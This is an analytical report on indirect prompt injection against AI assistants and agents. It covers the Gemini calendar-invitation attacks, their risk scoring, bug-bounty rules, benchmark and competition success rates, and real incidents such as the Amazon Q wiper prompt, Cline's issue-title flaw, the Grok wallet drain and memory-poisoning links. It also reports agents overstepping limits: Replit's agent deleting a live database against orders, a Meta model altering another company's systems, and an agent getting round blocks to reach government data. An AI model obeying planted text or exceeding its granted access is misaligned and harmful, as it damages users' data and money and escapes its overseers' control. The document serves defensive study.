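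Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to work on them. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google says it tested these changes internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, but its statement in the paper gives no figures from those tests. In the same statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products, with themselves as the only victims.

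### Scoring the damage

Nassi and colleagues compared the scenarios using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method combines a likelihood score with an impact score.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Nearly all the Gemini attacks get the same scores.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
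| Equipment | 3 | A laptop or phone is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs roughly the skills of a computing graduate |
| Opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker must know the victim's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | Less than a day |
| User's part | 2 | The victim makes a common request, such as asking about events |

The total is 15 and the average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because it is above the threshold of 2.4. Phishing scores 0 for the user's part because the victim also has to type in their details. Its average is about 2.2, which counts as "likely".

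The six factors don't include how likely the model is to follow the planted text. An attack that works once in fifty tries would get the same score as one that works every time, so "very likely" here means "easy to attempt".

A threat's impact is its highest rating across four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each rated from negligible to critical. Safety includes the user's mental health, and offensive content is one of the scale's examples of moderate harm. A deleted meeting is an example of minor operational harm, because the user can easily reschedule it. A grid then combines impact with likelihood. A very likely threat is a High risk if its impact is moderate and a Medium risk if its impact is minor. Under this method, abusive speech is a more serious threat than a deleted calendar event.

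Abusive speech ranks above the deleted event only because of the two definitions of harm, and both definitions are open to argument. The attack's likelihood score of 15 is the lowest that counts as "very likely". Taking one point off any factor would lower it to "likely", but the grid would still rate abusive speech High and the deleted event Medium.

A user can easily reschedule a deleted meeting only if they know it is gone. Gemini deleted a random event, and a user who hadn't yet looked at that day might find out only when somebody asked why they hadn't come. The amount of data lost also matters. The method rates an operation as severe if the user can reverse it only with significant effort, which would surely cover the loss of all 200 tasks in the hall's app. If that deletion were equally likely, it would be a Very High risk, two levels above the deletion of a single event and one above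 the abuse. Nassi and colleagues therefore showed that abuse is a higher risk than one small deletion, but not that offensive content is worse than lost data in general.

The score for abuse could be too low for some people. The message that Google Assistant read out might shake an adult for an hour, but it could endanger a teenager who was already thinking about suicide. The scale's highest safety level is for physical outcomes that threaten life, such as someone taking control of a moving car, and it is unclear how the scale would rate words that lead to self-harm.

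The researchers rate the risk as Critical in four of the 14 scenarios: the video call, the open windows, the leaked emails and the worm. They rate the leaked meetings and phishing as Very High, and four more, including the abuse and the boiler, as High. Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71 percent, are therefore rated High or above, but the paper gives 73 percent. Eleven out of 15 would be 73 percent, so the researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once for the invitation and once for the email.

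The researchers rate the risk of disinformation as Low, although they describe its impact as minor, which would make the risk Medium on their grid. Even Medium might be too low for some false statements. If a summary falsely told the hall's user that the gas boiler was safe, the physical danger could be greater than anything in the abuse test, but the method scores disinformation by its effect on the user's mood.

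### The risk that remains

Nassi and colleagues then scored the same threats again on the assumption that an assistant has five further defences:

- It keeps each agent's working text separate.
- It checks inputs and outputs against fixed rules.
- It compares its planned actions with those it would take without the outside text.
- It restricts or asks about actions that follow the reading of outside text.
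- It limits how many tools can run in a row.

They estimate that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months to get past this combination. The six factors fall to 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, averaging about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". The impact scores stay the same. The six worst threats drop to Medium, abusive speech to Low and the deleted event to Very Low.

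These scores are estimates of how hard an attack would be, and the researchers didn't attack an assistant that had the five defences. Google also installed a somewhat different set of defences. Its confirmations overlap with the list, but its link handling and classifiers are not on it. The lower scores therefore don't measure the risk that Gemini's users face today.

These likelihood scores are also close to the next category. "Unlikely" ends at 1.2, and one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely". The six worst threats would then be rated High instead of Medium. The zero for knowledge seems the easiest to dispute, because it means the attacker must know how the defences work. RSAC's researchers got past Apple's filters while partly guessing at their design. They were specialists, and Apple's filters differ from these five defences, but their success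 suggests that an attacker can sometimes succeed without inside knowledge.

### Is offensive output a security flaw?

Google's priorities differ from the researchers' ranking. In October 2025 it opened an AI bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It had already paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The most serious of the new programme's eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The standard reward is up to $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes the example of an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door.

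Kotsovinos and Flynn instead ask people to report offensive content through each product's feedback function, because it records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to retrain the model.

The rules appeared after Nassi and colleagues had made their report, so they didn't determine how Google handled it. Applied to five of the scenarios, they would probably give these results:

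| Outcome | Risk according to Nassi and colleagues | Probable treatment under Google's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open windows | Critical | Most serious category |
| Meeting titles sent to the attacker | Very High | Eligible as a data leak |
| Abusive speech | High | Excluded as a content problem |
| One deleted event | Medium | Most serious category, if the effect on security is clear |
| False information in saved memory | Low | Eligible as lasting manipulation of the victim's assistant |

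Lasting manipulation is eligible, according to SecurityWeek's account of the rules. The researchers and Google agree about the windows and the leak, but they rank the other three outcomes in nearly opposite order. Google also favoured attacks that change something before the new programme began. Its earlier criteria, in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, accepted hidden injections that alter a victim's account.

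Google's decisions about which reports earn a bounty depend partly on practical matters, though, such as whether it can judge the reports fairly, so they don't measure harm alone. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why Google wouldn't pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and therefore who found one first. Jailbreaks also usually affect only the session of the person who typed them, which makes the harm to users hard to assess.

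That second reason is a good one for a case like DPD's, where the customer asked the chatbot to swear. It doesn't apply to the invitation, because the person who heard the abuse had asked an innocent question about their week and someone else had chosen the answer.

A better argument for Google's position is that the attacker could have insulted the victim without Gemini, by putting the abuse in the invitation's title or in an email. In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible. The rule's examples concern what users do with a model, but by the same reasoning, abusive speech would add little to an attacker's powers. Opening someone's windows adds much more, because an ordinary email can't do that.

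The argument is weaker when the apparent source makes the words more believable. A stranger's email about a medical diagnosis looks like a hoax, but Google Assistant announced its diagnosis as something it had just read in the doctor's results. A false summary or a link to a fake sign-in page is also more believable when it comes from an assistant. Google's bounty includes phishing, but SecurityWeek describes that category as planted page code that persists and reaches other users, so a link that Gemini offers one person in one conversation might not qualify.

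Apple's division between model safety and attacks on the app leaves a similar gap. Apple judges the risk of attacks on the app by what an action does, so its system can treat deletion as high-risk, but a response that only insults the user contains no action to judge. RSAC's attack involves both model safety and an attack on the app, because an outsider gets round the restrictions to produce unsafe output. RSAC reported it through Apple's security research portal, and Apple responded by strengthening the operating system, so the two subjects were hard to separate in practice.

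It seems more useful to ask who steered a response before asking how bad it was, because an insult caused by an outsider is also evidence that the outsider controls the response. In Nassi and colleagues' tests, an invitation that produced abuse and one that deleted an event entered by the same route and differed mainly in their planted instructions. Preventing abusive language would therefore have left that route open.

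A user who hears abuse from an assistant usually can't tell whether a stranger was involved, and would naturally report it with the feedback button. The report goes to people whose job is to improve the model's behaviour. Unless they also check what the model read just before it answered, they may record the abuse as a fault in the model and never notice the stranger's invitation.

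## How often do such attacks succeed against current models?

In some 2026 tests, a single planted instruction succeeded against the newest large models less than 1% of the time. But an attacker can usually try again, and some ways of getting the instruction into the prompt work far more often than others. Success rates also depend heavily on test design, so a model with a low rate in one test may be no safer than a model with a high rate in another.

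### How a benchmark counts a success

A benchmark is a set of tests that researchers can run on different models. To test for prompt injection, they usually build a simulated app with working tools and invented data. They give the model an ordinary task from a user and plant instructions for a different goal in text the model will read. They then check whether the app's data changed as the attacker wanted.

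Many later tests build on *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat app Slack. For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains instructions to send the user's calendar to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code then inspects the simulated app, rather than the model's account of what it did, to see whether, say, an email was sent or money moved. The benchmark also tests whether a model can achieve the attacker's goal when the user openly asks for it, because a model that can't transfer money at all would otherwise look secure.

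Researchers usually report three numbers. Task success is the share of user tasks that the model completes when there is no attack, and task success under attack is the share it completes when planted text is present. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the model achieves the attacker's goal. One run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker, for example if the model puts the hall's urgent repairs on tomorrow's list and also deletes everything else.

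The 2024 version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Its authors concluded that it was hard for attackers and defenders alike, but they used fairly simple attacks on models that are now long out of date. An updated version has 949 attack cases. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection AI reports all three numbers for its own model, Beam, and ten other open-weight models, including these:

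| Model | Task success | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 87.6% | 86.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 67.5% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 75.3% | 62.9% | 32.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 50.1% | 1.2% |

Every attacked run used the same standard message, and the prompt contained no warning about such messages. With Inkling 1T, the message often achieved the attacker's goal and also cut task success by 32 points, which means many users would have lost both their answer and their data. Nemotron 3 Ultra's low attack success rate overstates its resistance, because the model completes few tasks even without an attack. Reflection AI attributes the low rate partly to the model not acting at all.

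A short warning in the prompt reduced the attack success rate to 1.1 percent for Inkling and 5.2 percent for gpt-oss. But all these figures are for one fixed message, and Kimi K3's zero means only that the message never worked in these 949 runs. In a second benchmark that Reflection AI ran, the same message worked against Kimi K3 0.2 percent of the time. Reflection AI also had the security company Gray Swan test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual prompt injection attempts rarely worked, but across a group of tests that included these, a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed test sets suggest. In Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such attackers got past defences whose reported attack success rates were at or near zero.

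Researchers also define success differently. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which people attacked AgentDojo tasks, and an attack counted as successful only if the model also completed the user's task. Their automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's goal.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition, which Gray Swan held with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of which were from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent of 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5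 Pro.

Participants could read the model's reply, change their text and try again. They also saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to cause, information that few real outsiders would have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that work within a single turn.

However, the concealment rule lowers the official success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but its final reply failed the judges' check in almost half of those cases. If a model deleted the hall's 200 tasks and then admitted it, the competition would record a failed attack even though the tasks were gone.

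Attacks can have a low success rate per attempt and still work in many scenarios. They succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate was 4.8 percent against agents with ordinary app tools, such as those for shopping or home automation, and 2.5 percent against coding agents. The tests used simulated agents rather than finished products, so they did not include an app's own safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm.

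### What the companies report

Several AI companies' system cards, which report safety results for new models, now include a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful attacks in its competitions. The attacks don't adapt to the model being tested. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* quoted the results for Claude Opus 5. An attacker had a 0.2 percent chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for the older Opus 4.8.

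OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5 percent chance of a successful attack against Astra within 15 attempts, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's test included any safeguards outside the model.

Opus 5 seems about four times as resistant as Astra in these figures, but the companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings, either of which could have changed the gap. Anthropic also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with 15 attempts and reported 20.0 percent, while OpenAI reported 27.0 percent for the same model. Each company's figures are better evidence that its own new model improved on the last.

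Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. It later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09 percent with safeguards on. The higher success rate seems more likely to be due to a harder test than a weaker model.

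Anthropic describes resistance to prompt injection as the largest gain in its tests of Opus 5 as an agent. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true success rate could still be about 2 percent, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of its indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent for the previous model, and 99.99 percent of its direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also resisted direct attacks better than attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI trains its models against this kind of attacker, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the models resist other kinds.

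OpenAI's closest test to an ordinary mail app involved "dots", assistants that run on Astra and handle a user's email without waiting for a request. OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails mixed with harmless ones, and none succeeded. It then let the attacker revise each email after seeing how the assistant responded, and none of those 2,638 attempts succeeded either. The assistants had instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, but human testers found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed the instructions.

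Outside researchers have tested earlier versions of Google's Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in the competition and ran them again on each model. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the set excludes the many attempts that had not worked on any model. They are also for the model alone, without the confirmations and classifiers that Google added to its assistant after the calendar attacks.

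### Instructions inside a skill

Skills, like the ones developers can supply to Siri AI, consist of instructions, so a model can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction in the file. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful instructions in 23 skills, paired them with user tasks in 202 combinations, and tested them on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with default settings. The attacks were fixed, and the attacker had to get the user to install the altered skill.

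Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting files or encrypting them for ransom. In single attempts, the agents carried these out 15.9 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, 18.3 percent with GPT-5.2 and 42.7 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. In the public competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the skill file.

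Other instructions could be legitimate, such as backing up each document to a particular server. With no policy covering them, the agents followed 41 to 79 percent of these instructions, depending on the model. Not all of those cases are clear failures, since a company might want its documents backed up. When Schmotz and colleagues added a policy that prohibited the action, most models followed the instructions less often, but every model still followed some of them.

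### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is below 100 percent because some attackers would succeed more than once and others not at all.

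Real attempts are rarely independent. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Applied to the 4.7 percent rate, the formula for independent attempts gives 38 percent within ten, which is close, but 99 percent within 100, which greatly overstates the risk.

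One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an app's features can't be attacked at all and attempts on the other half succeed 2 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts on a feature chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is 43 percent instead of 63, and further attempts can't raise it above 50 percent.

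Repeating nearly the same attack may also add little. In the skill tests, placing a harmful instruction at five different points in the file raised the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 15.9 to 19.4 percent, whereas five independent attempts would have raised it to about 58 percent. The two measured rates come from different sets of instructions, so the comparison is rough. But an attacker who learns from each reply becomes more likely to succeed. In the public competition, successes against some models rose sharply when participants apparently found an approach that worked in many scenarios.

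Safeguards outside the model can lower the success rate of attacks, but repeated attempts still raise it. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, while it operated a computer through its graphical interface, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

An attempt against the hall's to-do app could be a new entry on the Repairs list, and an outsider who added 100 of them would probably attract attention. Someone who attacks a popular mail app can instead send one email to each of 10,000 users. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, they could expect about 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Each user would receive only one of these emails, so the number wouldn't look unusual to them.

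### Are small models easier to steer?

The best available evidence on whether a small model on a phone is easier to manipulate than a large model in a data centre comes from comparing larger and smaller models from the same company. Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' sizes, so for those two companies "larger" here means the more capable model in the range.

| Test | Larger model | Smaller model |
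|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% |
| Browser attacks, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.5: 8.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.0% |
| Harmful instructions in skills | Claude Opus 4.5: 15.9% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.5% |
| Harmful instructions in skills | Gemini 3 Pro: 42.7% | Gemini 3 Flash: 62.2% |
| Updated AgentDojo | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 0.9% | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 17.9% |

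The browser figures come from Anthropic, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, both rates fell sharply, to 1.4 percent for Opus and 2.4 percent for Haiku.

The larger model did better in four of the five comparisons. Haiku did better in the skill tests, where the medium-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst of the three at 46.3 percent. The competition also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because Haiku reasoned before acting and Opus did not.

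A model's training seems to matter more than its size. DeepSeek's updated small model, V4.1 Flash, had an attack success rate of zero on the updated AgentDojo, lower than the larger V4 Pro's. Attacks succeeded far more often against Inkling 1T, which has about a trillion parameters if its name is accurate, than against Beam, which has half as many. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, and with 13 models that link could easily be due to chance.

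None of these comparisons includes a model that runs on a phone. The 76 percent success rate against Apple's on-device model came from a different kind of test, and RSAC did not run the same prompts on a large model. The claim about on-device models is plausible but untested. A developer could test it by running the same attacks against an on-device model and a server model in the same app.

However resistant an on-device model is to manipulation, an attacker can also test text on their own phone as often as they like before sending it to anyone. With a cloud model, those attempts would pass through the provider's servers, where the provider might notice them.

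### Offensive text and harmful tool calls

Nearly all the rates above measure harmful actions, mostly tool calls. Researchers can define these actions precisely and often check for them with ordinary code, but a person or another model usually has to judge whether a reply is abusive or misleading. Only two of the competition's 41 scenarios relied entirely on a judgement of the model's reply.

Companies publish many results on harmful text, but most concern users who ask for it. For example, OpenAI tested its models with difficult prompts that an automated attacker had written to get unsafe help with moderate violence. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 21.6 percent of them, Astra 94.7 percent and the smallest GPT-6 model, Luna, 77.0 percent. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

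Such tests help predict cases like DPD's, in which the customer asked the chatbot to swear. They poorly predict what happens when a stranger's text makes an assistant insult someone who asked an innocent question, because the user's request contains nothing the model would refuse. For that kind of attack, RSAC measured how often one small model produced offensive sentences, and Watson and colleagues tested five models, several of them now old, for falsified documents.

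There is much better data on how often outsiders can trigger harmful tool calls than on how often they can make a model produce harmful text. The developer of an app that only displays summaries therefore has few published rates to rely on. To measure the risk, they would have to plant false and abusive text in the app's own sources and compare each summary with the original.

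## Has app data been changed this way outside the laboratory?

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases in which an outsider's text deleted or altered an ordinary user's data in a consumer app. Some attackers have planted instructions on websites telling models to delete visitors' files, and one drained a cryptocurrency wallet by steering a chatbot's public reply. But most known attacks on products whose models can use tools involve software for programmers, and surveys of planted text on the web don't show whether any model followed it.

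### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. A program looked for typical phrases, but most of the matches were harmless, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection. Gemini was therefore used to check whether each match was out of place or belonged to the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

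Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Other site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI agents away. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some sites had instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work. Most of the people responsible seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

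Google doesn't say how many pages contained injections and didn't test whether any model followed them, so a rate can't be calculated from the billions of pages in each snapshot. It reports that malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, so it can't show how often attackers use emails, calendar invitations or shared lists, which are more likely routes into an app like the hall's. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google's results don't show this.

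*Fooling AI Agents*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in March 2026, describes 12 injections found in the company's own monitoring data. Four were meant to trigger unauthorised payments, including a donation, the purchase of a pair of running shoes and a transfer of $5,000. Another was meant to destroy data, and others to produce praise for a spa or a flattering verdict on a job applicant. Of all the injections the company found, 28.6 percent were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 percent to destroy data and 9.5 percent to get past AI content moderation.

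Palo Alto Networks rates an injection's severity by what it is meant to do, because the company has little information about which attacks succeed. A crude deletion command therefore counts as critical even if no model has ever followed it. In the company's most prominent case, a scam page selling glasses contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a live ad-checking system.

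A third search, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, found ten injections on live sites, including attempts at fraud and data destruction. Neither Google nor Forcepoint saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint noticed that several sites shared templates, which suggests that some attackers have organised tools. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such attacks, so they have some interest in making the threat look serious.

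### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies have tried to change what consumer assistants remember about them. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages that opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt can also include an instruction to save the company in the assistant's memory as a trusted source. Microsoft (2026) observed such attempts across several assistants. It found more than 50 of these prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: ‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*.

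This is the closest known case to user data being altered in consumer apps, since a memory is a saved record that can influence answers for months. But Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied, so the figures don't show that any particular user's memory changed. Some assistants may well have saved the entry. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* points out that users might not have realised this. They would also have had little reason to check.

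In November 2026 David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that such attacks came mainly from researchers and that attackers weren't yet using them broadly. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if by "attackers" he meant criminals, because the 31 companies in those findings were looking for customers.

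### Two coding assistants

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. In July 2025 an outsider put a destructive prompt into the extension. Someone claiming responsibility said they had submitted a change to its public code on 13 July and received administrator credentials, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Version 1.84.0, which Amazon released four days later, included the prompt. The prompt was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025).

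*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, explains more plainly how the outsider got in. An access token with broader permissions than it needed let the outsider add the code, and the release process then included it automatically. The code reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed nothing on their systems. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

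The outsider altered the product itself, much as a hostile router alters a response, so a defence that screens emails or web pages for instructions wouldn't have helped. People often call this a prompt injection, although the outsider didn't plant text in something the assistant was reading. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that figure covers all versions and doesn't show how many people had the bad one. A mistake by the attacker protected those who did.

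The attack on Cline, another AI coding assistant, began with a vulnerability to prompt injection. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to sort the problem reports, or issues, that people submit on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), explains how instructions in an issue's title could have led to the theft of credentials for publishing Cline's software.

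The agent wasn't allowed to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with the job that prepared nightly releases. An attacker who got the agent to run commands could replace files in the cache. The nightly job, which had access to the publishing credentials, would then run those files.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a service that distributes software packages. On 17 February someone used the npm credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Downloading that version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program.

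The altered version was available for about eight hours. Cline replaced it, cancelled the credential and stopped using long-lived credentials for npm. Rizwan says that the altered version contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. He doesn't say how many people installed it. The attack put software they hadn't asked for on their computers, but it didn't alter any app records.

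The evidence that an injection started this is strong but circumstantial. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title, but does not identify the title that was actually used. Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows another account opening and closing a series of test issues on 31 January, nine days before Khan published. Someone else had therefore probably found the flaw and used it to steal the credential.

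### A drained wallet

The clearest loss involves Grok and Bankrbot, a bot run by a separate company, Bankr, to carry out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts on X. Bankrbot had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. Bankr's founder says in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that posts from Grok's account controlled the wallet and nobody at xAI administered it.

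In May 2026 an attacker sent the Grok-linked wallet a digital token that expanded what it was allowed to transfer, then posted an encoded message on X. Grok reportedly decoded the message in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order. It transferred 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The founder said about 80 percent of the money had come back and the rest was in dispute.

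Some details are uncertain because the attacker's message had been deleted, so CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relied partly on other people's descriptions. But the founder acknowledged the loss, and the general mechanism is clear. Grok only had to produce a sentence, because another company's software accepted that sentence as permission to move money.

In March 2025, Grok's posts had already led Bankrbot to create 17 new cryptocurrency tokens, and Bankrbot's developers stopped it from responding to Grok, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). By May 2026 the bot was evidently acting on Grok's posts again. The theft isn't a case of altered consumer data, because the wallet belonged to a chatbot's account. A similar attack on a person's wallet would count if that person had also let a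 bot act on text that strangers can influence.

### A cloud provider's error messages

In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that some ordinary queries returned a long block of instructions addressed to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the agent's own instructions and a list of its tools, none of which had anything to do with the queries.

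Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the text, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such requests as prompts. The developer provided none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The text contained only a request for information, so an agent that followed it would have leaked data but not changed any. Still, the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers in reply to the user's request, so a developer who distrusted only text from strangers would have let it through.

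### Changes that no attacker asked for

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service for building apps, deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it not to change anything. No outsider had planted an instruction. The agent could do this because it had write access to the live data and the customer's order was only text in the prompt.

In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and made changes there, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Irregular, a testing firm, had given the model internet access by mistake, and the model exploited a flaw in the other company's service. Meta hasn't named that company or explained what the model changed.

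Both incidents show how much damage a model can do when it has more access than its task requires, though neither is evidence that outsiders can steer a model. An attacker who gained control of Replit's agent could have deleted the same database with the same command, so the accidents are as informative as the attacks for a developer deciding which tools to give a model.

They are much less informative about how often such things happen. Nobody has published the number of sessions in which an agent had similar access and did no harm, so the rate of deletions could be one in a thousand sessions or one in ten million. Minor cases, such as an agent deleting a single row and putting it back, are also unlikely to make the news. The attacks on Amazon Q, Cline and Grok's wallet likewise show that such attacks can happen, but the risk can't be calculated without knowing how many were attempted.

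### What the record can miss

A user who opens a to-do app and finds 200 tasks missing will probably complain. But if an injection moves a boiler inspection from May to June, the user may assume they typed the wrong month. False memories are even harder to spot because their effects may appear weeks or months later.

Organisations with security staff can be slow to notice too. An AI agent doing research got round blocks and accessed Australian government data without authorisation. Months passed before anyone noticed, according to a security executive in The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026). No attacker was directing the agent, and an attacker would have had more reason to hide the access.

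Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. Alibaba Cloud explained its error messages after a developer had posted about them, and Cline did not answer Khan's private report until he went public more than five weeks later. A company that keeps no transcripts may not know that an injection has happened.

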